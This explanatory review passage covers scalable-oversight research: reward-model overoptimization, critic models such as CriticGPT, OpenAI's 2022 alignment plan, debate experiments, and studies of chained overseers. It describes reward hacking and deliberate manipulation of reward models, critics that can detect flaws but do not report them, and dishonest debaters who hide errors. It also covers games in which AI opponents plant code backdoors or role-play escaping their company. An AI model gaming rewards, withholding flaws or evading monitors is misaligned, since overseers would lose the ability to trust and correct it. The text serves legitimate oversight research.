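InstructGPT still made mistakes, and sensible feedback may have caused some of them. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers had told labelers to favor answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging in general.

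### How much optimization a reward model can take

The researchers trained the policy against a fixed reward model, a setup that had led to reward hacking in Atari and in the 2020 summarization experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how quickly reward hacking happens.

Collecting enough human judgments to trace the whole process would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its "gold" score as the truth, much like the hidden game score in the Atari experiments. The model judged 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those judgments. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

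They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's own score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy, so that a larger $d$ means that the policy has moved further. The gold score $R$, relative to the starting policy, followed the formulas

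$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In each formula, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Their values differ between the two methods.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. The gain falls to zero at $d = 5$, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before optimization. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula based on experiments with up to 1,000 responses, then checked that it still held at 60,000.

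Several of their results bear on how to build a reward model:

- **Size.** Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could optimize against them for longer.
- **Data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more data helped.
- **Policy.** A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. A stronger policy did not exploit the proxy more, though the researchers tried only two sizes.
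- **KL penalty.** The penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without it.

The last result weakens the case for using the KL penalty against reward hacking, although the researchers warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

Their formula may also explain why fresh feedback worked so well in Atari. Suppose the developers cover the same distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the gold score ends up $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single reward model. If $d$ is the distance that maximizes the gold score under a single reward model, that score is $\beta d$, so four rounds would multiply it by about 2.4. The researchers didn't test this prediction, and it can't hold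 for an unlimited number of rounds.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization still occurs with these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

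Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of feedback. They proved, for a simplified model, that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible responses, $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this ceiling and may only exploit the reward model's errors. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%.

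The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so judging one response gives no information about another. Real reward models generalize between similar responses, which is the point of training them. Even so, the predicted growth matched experiments in which proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from a reward model with 70 billion. Buying more comparisons, if done alone, is therefore likely to bring sharply diminishing returns in preventing reward hacking.

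All these measurements come from experiments with a model as the judge, not from products in use. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not. The deliberate cheating Rogero described in 2026 suggests that models have since gained this ability.

The experiments also leave out errors in human judgment, such as believing that the robot hand had grasped an object when it only seemed to. Gao and colleagues name recursive reward modeling as an approach to that problem.

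### A critic as the helper agent

A critic is a helper agent that lists flaws in the main agent's work. It fills the same role as the agent that looks for a plan's worst flaw in the 2018 scheme. The person judging the work only has to confirm each flaw, which should be easier than finding it. For example, a programmer who missed a bug can often confirm it in a minute once someone points to the line.

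Saunders, Yeh and colleagues built the first such critic at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). The main task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Labelers wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries about more than 2,000 passages. They also wrote critiques, judged whether critiques were helpful, and rewrote faulty summaries. The researchers trained a single model on all these tasks, so whatever it learned for writing summaries was also available for critiquing them. They used only behavioral cloning, without reinforcement learning.

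For example, one summary of a story about a king gave the setting as a medieval kingdom. A critique was that it should have mentioned the video game setting, since the king is a character in Minecraft.

To test whether the critic helped people, the researchers gave labelers longer passages and asked them to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Half the labelers also saw eight critiques written by the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. The summaries were written by the model, by a person doing the task honestly, or by a person who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

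Labelers given critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for labelers without critiques, and the average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor omissions, but the labelers also found more serious errors.

A higher count could simply mean that people accept whatever criticism they are shown. The summaries with hidden flaws provide a check, because the person who wrote each one knew what was wrong with it:

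| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that the writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of flaws that were valid hardly changed, so the critiques did not make people noticeably more gullible. But even with help, more than half of the labelers missed the hidden flaw. The researchers had also told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so some of the benefit may have come from the critic covering the passage more thoroughly than they did.

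The task was easy to judge, taking people up to about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues present the result only as a proof of concept. They did not train a summarizer on the assisted judgments. They list that as a next step, followed by critics that help people judge other critics, which would have been the second level of the recursion.

### Flaws that a model can detect but doesn't describe

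A critic is only useful if it reports the flaws it can recognize. To find out whether it does, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers from the same model:

- **Detection.** The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower estimate.
- **Critique.** The model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

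If detection picks better answers than critique does, the model has information about their quality that its critiques don't convey. This was true for the summaries, even though only the critique method had a person checking the model's work. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, although those answers were harder to criticize. But the gap between detection and critique stayed about the same because larger models also got better at detection.

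The gap appeared in a logic puzzle that involves finding true and false values to satisfy a formula, but not in every task. On addition problems and multiple-choice reading questions, using critiques to pick answers gave better results than using detection.

The researchers offer an innocent explanation for part of the gap in summarization. The model may have recognized the styles of particular labelers and associated some of them with more mistakes. It could then correctly predict that an answer was probably flawed without identifying the flaw. But the gap could also include flaws that the model could identify but had not learned to put into words.

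The second possibility is a problem for recursive reward modeling. Training rewards a helper for reports that people find convincing, so a flaw that is hard to explain earns little or no reward. If the main agent's worst flaws are hard to explain, people will approve its work no matter how capable the helper is. Saunders and colleagues say that their approach doesn't address flaws that a model can't put into words, and they think such flaws may be a core difficulty of alignment.

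### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT with reinforcement learning and tested it on real programming work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which belongs to the GPT-4 family. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer from ChatGPT, quotes parts of the answer, and comments on what is wrong with them. Leike was a coauthor, though he had left OpenAI by the time the paper appeared.

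In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's location started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could get around this by giving another folder a name that began the same way.

People had difficulty judging critiques of ordinary code, because a critique may make an obscure claim or miss a bug that they don't notice either. The researchers therefore paid contractors to put bugs in. The training went as follows:

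1. A contractor edited one of ChatGPT's answers to add a subtle bug and wrote an explanation of it, as if they had caught it in a code review. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least one time in three.
2. The same contractor compared several critiques of the altered code, and rated whether each one caught the bug, left out other serious problems, or complained about problems that were trivial or didn't exist.
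3. A reward model trained on the overall ratings.
4. The critic trained to score well on the reward model.

Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded expert. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. Inserting bugs is a practical way to train a helper when nobody can fully check its reports, but it only works for flaws that people know how to create.

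For comparison with CriticGPT, the researchers had contractors from the same pool that OpenAI used for ChatGPT write critiques. These contractors had a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. Other contractors, who didn't know where a critique came from, preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time, but 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself.

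The lower figure is the better guide to everyday use, because inserted bugs differ from a model's natural mistakes. But a person had already caught each of the natural bugs in the test, so the figure is weak evidence about bugs that people usually miss.

CriticGPT's main weakness was that it reported bugs that did not exist. It did so less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. The researchers could reduce these false reports by choosing shorter critiques, but shorter critiques also missed more real bugs. The researchers did not know which balance between false reports and missed bugs would produce the best training data.

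They also let contractors start from CriticGPT's critique and edit it. On the natural bugs, the three arrangements compared as follows:

| Who wrote the critique | Serious problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| A person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Working with the critic made contractors more thorough, and they removed some of its false claims. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. The model did most of the searching for bugs, and the contractors mainly filtered its comments. The 2018 proposal intended this division of labor, but it means that a bug the critic misses will probably go undetected.

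CriticGPT also found errors outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave flawless-rated answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, since CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group. Still, it shows that contractors were approving flawed answers in the data used to train ChatGPT.

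The researchers did not train a programming model on the assisted judgments, which would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better model, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent biases. A policy could learn to exploit those biases, as it exploits errors in a reward model. The code samples were also short and lacked the many interacting files of a real project.

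McAleese and colleagues call critiques "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling and say they don't know when a second step would be appropriate. The two critique studies therefore support the claim that a helper can improve people's verdicts, but they provide no evidence for or against the next claim in the induction argument, that these verdicts can train a better agent that then serves as a helper.

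### OpenAI's strategy of August 2022

The critics were part of a broader plan. Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set it out in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published on August 24. It had three pillars:

1. Train AI systems using human feedback.
2. Train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems.
3. Train AI systems to do alignment research.

InstructGPT was the main example of the first pillar. OpenAI did not expect this method to be enough for artificial general intelligence, because the method depends on people judging a model's work accurately.

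The second pillar was meant to deal with this, and OpenAI said its main direction there was based on recursive reward modeling. It cited the book summarizer, the critique model from Saunders and colleagues, and a model that looked up facts on the web and supplied quotes and links. It was also preparing a set of programming tasks that people would find very difficult to evaluate without help.

The third pillar went beyond the 2018 proposal. OpenAI knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working indefinitely as AI improved, and thought finding one would probably be very hard for people. It wanted instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. Researchers would gradually shift from producing ideas to reviewing the system's. In an essay that March, Leike had called such a system a minimal viable product for alignment, reusing a phrase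 from the 2018 proposal.

The plan depends on Assumption 2 holding for alignment research, which has to be easier to evaluate than to produce. OpenAI believed it was substantially easier, especially with AI assistance. It also argued that the system would need only human-level ability in a few fields, and that language models are well suited to the job, partly because they don't pursue goals of their own "out of the box".

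OpenAI acknowledged five limits:

- The plan gave too little weight to interpretability and to making models robust, and OpenAI was not investing enough in either.
- AI assistance could amplify small biases, inconsistencies or weaknesses in the assistant.
- Aligning artificial general intelligence might involve very different problems from aligning the models of 2022.
- The hardest problems might have nothing to do with providing a good training signal.
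- The least capable system that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless it was properly aligned.

The third limit still matters even if training on human feedback keeps working. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" despite some issues, but presents the larger problem as hard and unsolved.

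### Objections and Leike's replies

In late 2022, *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* invited people to criticize OpenAI's alignment plan, and a reply from OpenAI's side welcomed the criticism. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, one of the longer responses, took its author about a week. Leike defended the strategy that December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

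*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* objects that an AI system able to do alignment research could also speed up AI research in general, making AI dangerous before anyone has solved alignment. Leike had raised the problem himself in March 2022, writing that most of the time spent on experimental alignment research goes into the same work as other machine learning research. He answered that other machine learning research would probably be automated anyway as soon as models were capable enough, so OpenAI's plan wouldn't change the overall pace. The critic found this answer confusing. It may defend OpenAI against the charge of making things worse, but it gives no reason to expect that alignment research will stay ahead.

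A second objection concerns whether people can recognize good alignment research. Leike replied that if they can't, even with AI assistance, then they also can't tell which human proposals are worth adopting, so assistance would leave them no worse off. Any approach does require someone to judge the proposals, but people who can judge human proposals well enough may still misjudge those of a system trained on their approval. Human researchers don't write thousands of proposals and keep the ones that score best with a particular reviewer, whereas training on approval does something close to that. Gao and colleagues had measured how such selection makes the score misleading.

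Others objected that the plan puts off the main problem. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary from 2023, argues that the plan doesn't make the hard parts of alignment easier. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* calls such plans an admission of defeat, because companies that can't solve the problem are relying on AI to solve it for them, which nobody has done before. Leike's March essay had conceded that the problem might be too hard for people. He argued that an assistant has to meet a lower standard than a finished solution. It needn't be smarter than the best human experts, use the open internet or reveal everything it knows, provided that some of what it says is helpful.

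The lower standard is plausible for a system that suggests experiments, because people can run them and check the results. It is less plausible for a system that takes over most of the research, which was OpenAI's stated goal. To trust such a system, researchers have to know that it isn't withholding or distorting important results, and the system was supposed to help them solve the problem of knowing this about an AI.

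In the forum discussion of Leike's essay, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter called help from early AI systems a significant reason for optimism, but saw many ways in which delegating alignment work to them could fail. The commenter thought it was about equally important for people to keep working on alignment themselves. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a later essay that adopts Leike's term, concludes that there is "a real shot" at doing it safely, but that failure is also plausible. It proposes automating conceptual research last and using the results of other automated research to make that step safer. Conceptual work may be as hard to evaluate as moral philosophy, which Leike had thought unsuitable for recursive reward modeling.

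In 2023 Leike told 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely going to work", partly because he believed that alignment research, too, is easier to evaluate than to produce. By then OpenAI had made the approach the basis of a new Superalignment team, which he led with the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

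## Oversight of stronger models, 2023–2026

OpenAI's critic models improved people's verdicts, but the induction argument also requires that such help work when the judge knows much less than the model under review, that training on the verdicts produce an agent that behaves as intended, and that errors stay bounded as the process repeats. Since 2023, several research groups, most of them unconnected to Leike's team, have tested parts of this argument.

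### Leike's move to Anthropic

OpenAI started the Superalignment team in July 2023, gave it four years, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's goal was to build an AI system that does alignment research about as well as people, which had been the third pillar of OpenAI's 2022 strategy. Filan and Leike discussed this goal in episode 24 of AXRP (2023).

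In December 2023 the team published its best-known result, which did not involve helpers. Burns and colleagues, including Leike, trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks but still fell well short of what it could do with correct labels. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalization, because the student does better than the supervisor whose labels it learned from. If reward models generalize in the same way, they can be more accurate than the judgments they are trained on, which would help keep errors bounded.

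Leike resigned in May 2024, writing on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. He joined Anthropic the same month and now leads a team there whose work includes scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization.

In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, Leike wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever, because simple interventions had made that winter's models much better behaved than those of early 2025. But he described this as alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce. His team had spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear measure of success, and had made little progress. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had little to improve. Leike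 and his colleagues had proposed recursive reward modeling for tasks that people find hard to judge.

Google DeepMind pursues the same goal under the name amplified oversight. In 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues there described the aim as supervision close to what a person would give if they fully understood why an AI system produced its output. DeepMind's researchers have studied debate in particular, through experiments and theory.

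### Debate as a source of reward labels

Debate can help a weak judge simply by supplying information. In some earlier experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not see, and they helped by quoting from it. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind used weak models as judges and found that debate helped much less when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate gives more accurate training labels in this harder case. A strong model proposes a solution, and a critic based on the same model agrees or disagrees with it. Both argue their case, and a weaker model then labels the solution as correct or incorrect. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer argues for its solution and no critic replies. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual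 puzzles from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, so a computer could check every label.

The table's last column gives the change in the judge's score, in points out of 100, when debate replaces consultancy. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

| Task | Strong model (share it solves alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Change with debate |
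|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. The first Qwen pairing gained only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, so part of the benefit depends on the prompt.

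Where debate helped, it mostly made judges less likely to approve wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected correct solutions about as often as before. For reward modeling, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because approving flawed work trains the policy to produce more of it, while rejecting good work means the policy misses some reward.

Elasky and colleagues trace the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked the solutions far less often when they had a critic. How much better a model was at checking solutions than at producing them did not predict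 which pairings would gain. Assumption 2, that evaluating is often easier than producing, is therefore not enough to make a helper useful, because the helper also has to notice things the judge would miss.

The rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate with fewer resources. This favors simple critics like OpenAI's, at least when the debaters aren't trained to win.

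The experiment supports the premise that help improves a weak judge's verdicts, even when the judge knows much less than the model it assesses. It covered only five pairings, so the explanation for when help works is still a hypothesis. Elasky and colleagues didn't train a policy on the labels, so the premise that better verdicts produce a better agent remained untested.

### People who agree with the model

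Human judges, too, can listen to the model instead of checking. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people knew that a model was right most but not all of the time. This is realistic, since evaluators of a leading model will usually expect it to be competent.

In the first study, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a simple debate, and the others went straight to a conversation with it. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

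In the second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and checked them online. One group also had the model's guidance on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers afterward, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chat assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the assistant for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the original success could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't, so the benefit should shrink as models improve.

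These results count against the premise that help makes people better judges, but only for very basic kinds of help. Neither study used a model trained to find flaws, unlike OpenAI's critique experiments. The studies show that tests of any oversight method need to compare it with simply trusting the model, a stronger baseline than an unaided person.

### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the recursion itself. Its hypothesis, which extends Assumption 2, is that if criticizing an answer is easier than producing one, then criticizing a critique may be easier still, and so on at each higher level.

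At the first level, a reviewer reads two answers to a question, compares them and gives their own answer. A second-level reviewer sees both answers and two first-level reviews, and a third-level reviewer also sees two second-level reviews. The researchers began with people at every level, recruiting 32 university graduates and using sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams.

Accuracy rose at each level. People answering directly scored 66% on high school mathematics and 49% on English reading. Accuracy at successive levels of review was 83%, 91% and 94% in mathematics, and 58%, 61% and 67% in English. Because the higher levels draw on more people's work, the researchers compared them with majority votes requiring about the same total effort. A vote of seven independent answers reached 86% in mathematics and 57% in English, both lower than a single third-level review. Reviewers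 took no longer at the higher levels, although they had more to read.

The researchers then had AI models write everything except the final review. They chose harder questions, on which the models did better than the participants. The table shows how often people were right.

| Questions and model | Without help | Reviewing answers | Reviewing critiques | Reviewing critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
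| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the gain over unaided people comes from seeing the model's answers at all. A fairer baseline is the accuracy of the AI output that people were reviewing. Averaged over the four rows, people beat it by about 5 points at each of the first two levels and by about 2 at the third. In three of the four rows, accuracy fell from the second level to the third, but only by one to three of the 64 questions in each test, which may be noise. Still, the results give little reason to expect a fourth or fifth level to help.

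When AI models did the reviewing at every level, the gains were small and inconsistent. On difficult questions, when two models' answers disagreed and one was right, an AI reviewer picked the right answer about half the time. When both were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B corrected them in about 1% of cases, and Gemma 2 9B did so in 14% at the first level but only 3% at the third. Adding levels of review by these models almost never removes an error once both outputs under review contain it.

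This study bears on whether errors stay bounded as help passes from level to level. They stayed bounded for three levels when people filled every role. With AI helpers, two levels worked, but the third is doubtful. The models were small and had not been trained to write critiques, so better critics might do better. But nothing rewarded these models for misleading the reviewers, as reinforcement learning would.

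### Chains of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, considered models that do try to defeat their overseers. They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to catch or contain an opponent called Houdini:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers have to work out which player is secretly killing them.
- **Debate.** A judge hears two debaters argue for different answers and tries to pick the right one.
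- **Backdoor Code.** A reviewer looks for hidden behavior in a program that another model has altered.
- **Wargames.** In a role-play with a third model as narrator, an AI tries to escape from the company that built it, and a monitor tries to stop it.

The researchers gave each model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating is $G$ and Houdini's is $H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

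$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H - G)/400}}$$

They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis. In Backdoor Code it helped Houdinis more, because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they got better at hiding their changes.

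The researchers used the fitted ratings to calculate how often a chain of oversight would succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its success rate is the product of the rates for each step.

A made-up example shows why a chain can help. Suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, that each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings, and that the target is 1,000 points stronger than the first Guard. In a single step, the Guard is 600 points behind and wins 3% of the time. With five steps of 200 points each, every Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 25% of the time. With 20 steps, each Guard wins 88% of the time, but the chain succeeds only 8% of the time because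 every extra step is another chance to lose.

Engels and colleagues calculated the best possible success rate when the target's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time.

| Game | Success rate of the best chain |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

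A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so the figure for that game looks much better than it is. The rates are lower for stronger targets in all four games.

These figures are discouraging for the premise that errors stay bounded over many steps. However, they are calculated from separate games, since the researchers never ran a chain. The calculation counts every failure as final, whereas people using recursive reward modeling judge many pieces of work and may correct a mistake later. It also assumes that the steps are independent, which is too optimistic if similar models have the same weaknesses. Finally, the induction argument requires the opponent to become a trustworthy overseer for the next step, but the games involve no training, so a Guard that catches its opponent does not make it trustworthy.

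### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Helpers can also fail when they are honest and as capable as the model they examine. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when they tested debate with people in every role, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows the number isn't prime, but no known method can factor it in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims the number has no smaller prime factors, picks a dividing point, and says there are none below it and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is wrong but doesn't know which. Whichever claim the honest debater chooses, the dishonest debater can divide it again, and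 the debate will almost certainly end on a small claim that is true.

A judge could probably see through this particular trick, but Barnes and Christiano found that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and that these arguments were hard to tell from honest ones. To build one, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. A correct argument can also be long and depend on every step, so a dishonest opponent can say that it must contain an error somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and sees no flaw in the steps they check.

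Barnes and Christiano thought that this might be an important limit on iterated amplification as well as debate. It would also affect recursive reward modeling. A helper that looks for a plan's worst flaw may detect that the plan won't work without having anything specific to show the person. The induction argument's assumption that an aligned helper is enough for an accurate verdict would then be false.

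Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Their version has four stages:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely the subclaims are to be true, both separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits it into further subclaims.
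4. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

The prover earns reward by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while also saying that exactly one is false, so the conclusion fails. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate of 90% is only 10 points too low. If the prover splits that subclaim into ten in the same way, the next error is only about 1 point. The prover therefore can't earn much by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

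Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's reward in this way with not much more compute than the prover uses. They also proved that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover can answer every subclaim it relies on and the argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$ of changing.

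If 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If those 100 are chosen at random, each of the 400 has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a $\rho$ of 10. If the best available argument is less stable than the rules allow for, the prover may lose even though the answer is right, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept as the safer kind of error.

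The result is an advance on a problem that had no known answer, but it has serious limitations. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round, or about a billion for ten. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover is only $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for a debate that divides the question $d$ times, or 1/4,096 if $\rho$ is 4 and $d$ is 5, which would be a very weak training signal. Three of the researchers found an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version and corrected it with a new definition of stability. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

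How much this helps depends on whether the questions people care about have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgments. That is reasonable, but a long computer program can fail because of one wrong line, and its developers still need to know whether it is safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that extensive tests could provide the stability that a line-by-line argument lacks.

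*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removed another assumption, that one of the two models in a debate argues for the truth. Debate guarantees a right verdict only if this holds, but people need oversight most when they can't trust any model. The paper's method uses a single untrusted model that its operators can return to an earlier state. The operators ask about one part of the model's work, rewind it and ask about another. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first question, because it has no record of that question after the rewind.

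This method also requires robustness. Suppose a conclusion rests on a million small human judgments and stays the same unless more than 1% of them change. To defend a false conclusion, a model then has to misreport more than 10,000 judgments, and a person who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. In an experiment based on recognizing handwritten digits, the checker needed about 76 such judgments, even for a calculation that used 67 million. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the operators don't rewind. It also applies only to work that someone can write out as a fixed calculation, so it doesn't cover the way people judge a novel or a business plan.

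### Biases that evaluators share

All of these schemes let AI models do part of the judging, and models have biases as judges. Zheng and colleagues (2023), cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that strong language models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time. But the models also tended to favor answers because of their position or length, or because the models had written them.

A model's bias in favor of its own output is a particular problem for recursive reward modeling. If the helper and the main agent are copies of one network, the helper may rate the work it is supposed to criticize too highly, which weakens the premise that errors stay bounded.

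### Automated alignment researchers

In a January 2026 essay, Leike described an automated alignment researcher, the Superalignment team's original goal, as "in sight" and reported that AI was already writing almost all of his team's research code. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which they gave AI agents a research problem from Leike's own field: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weak one.

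They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}$$

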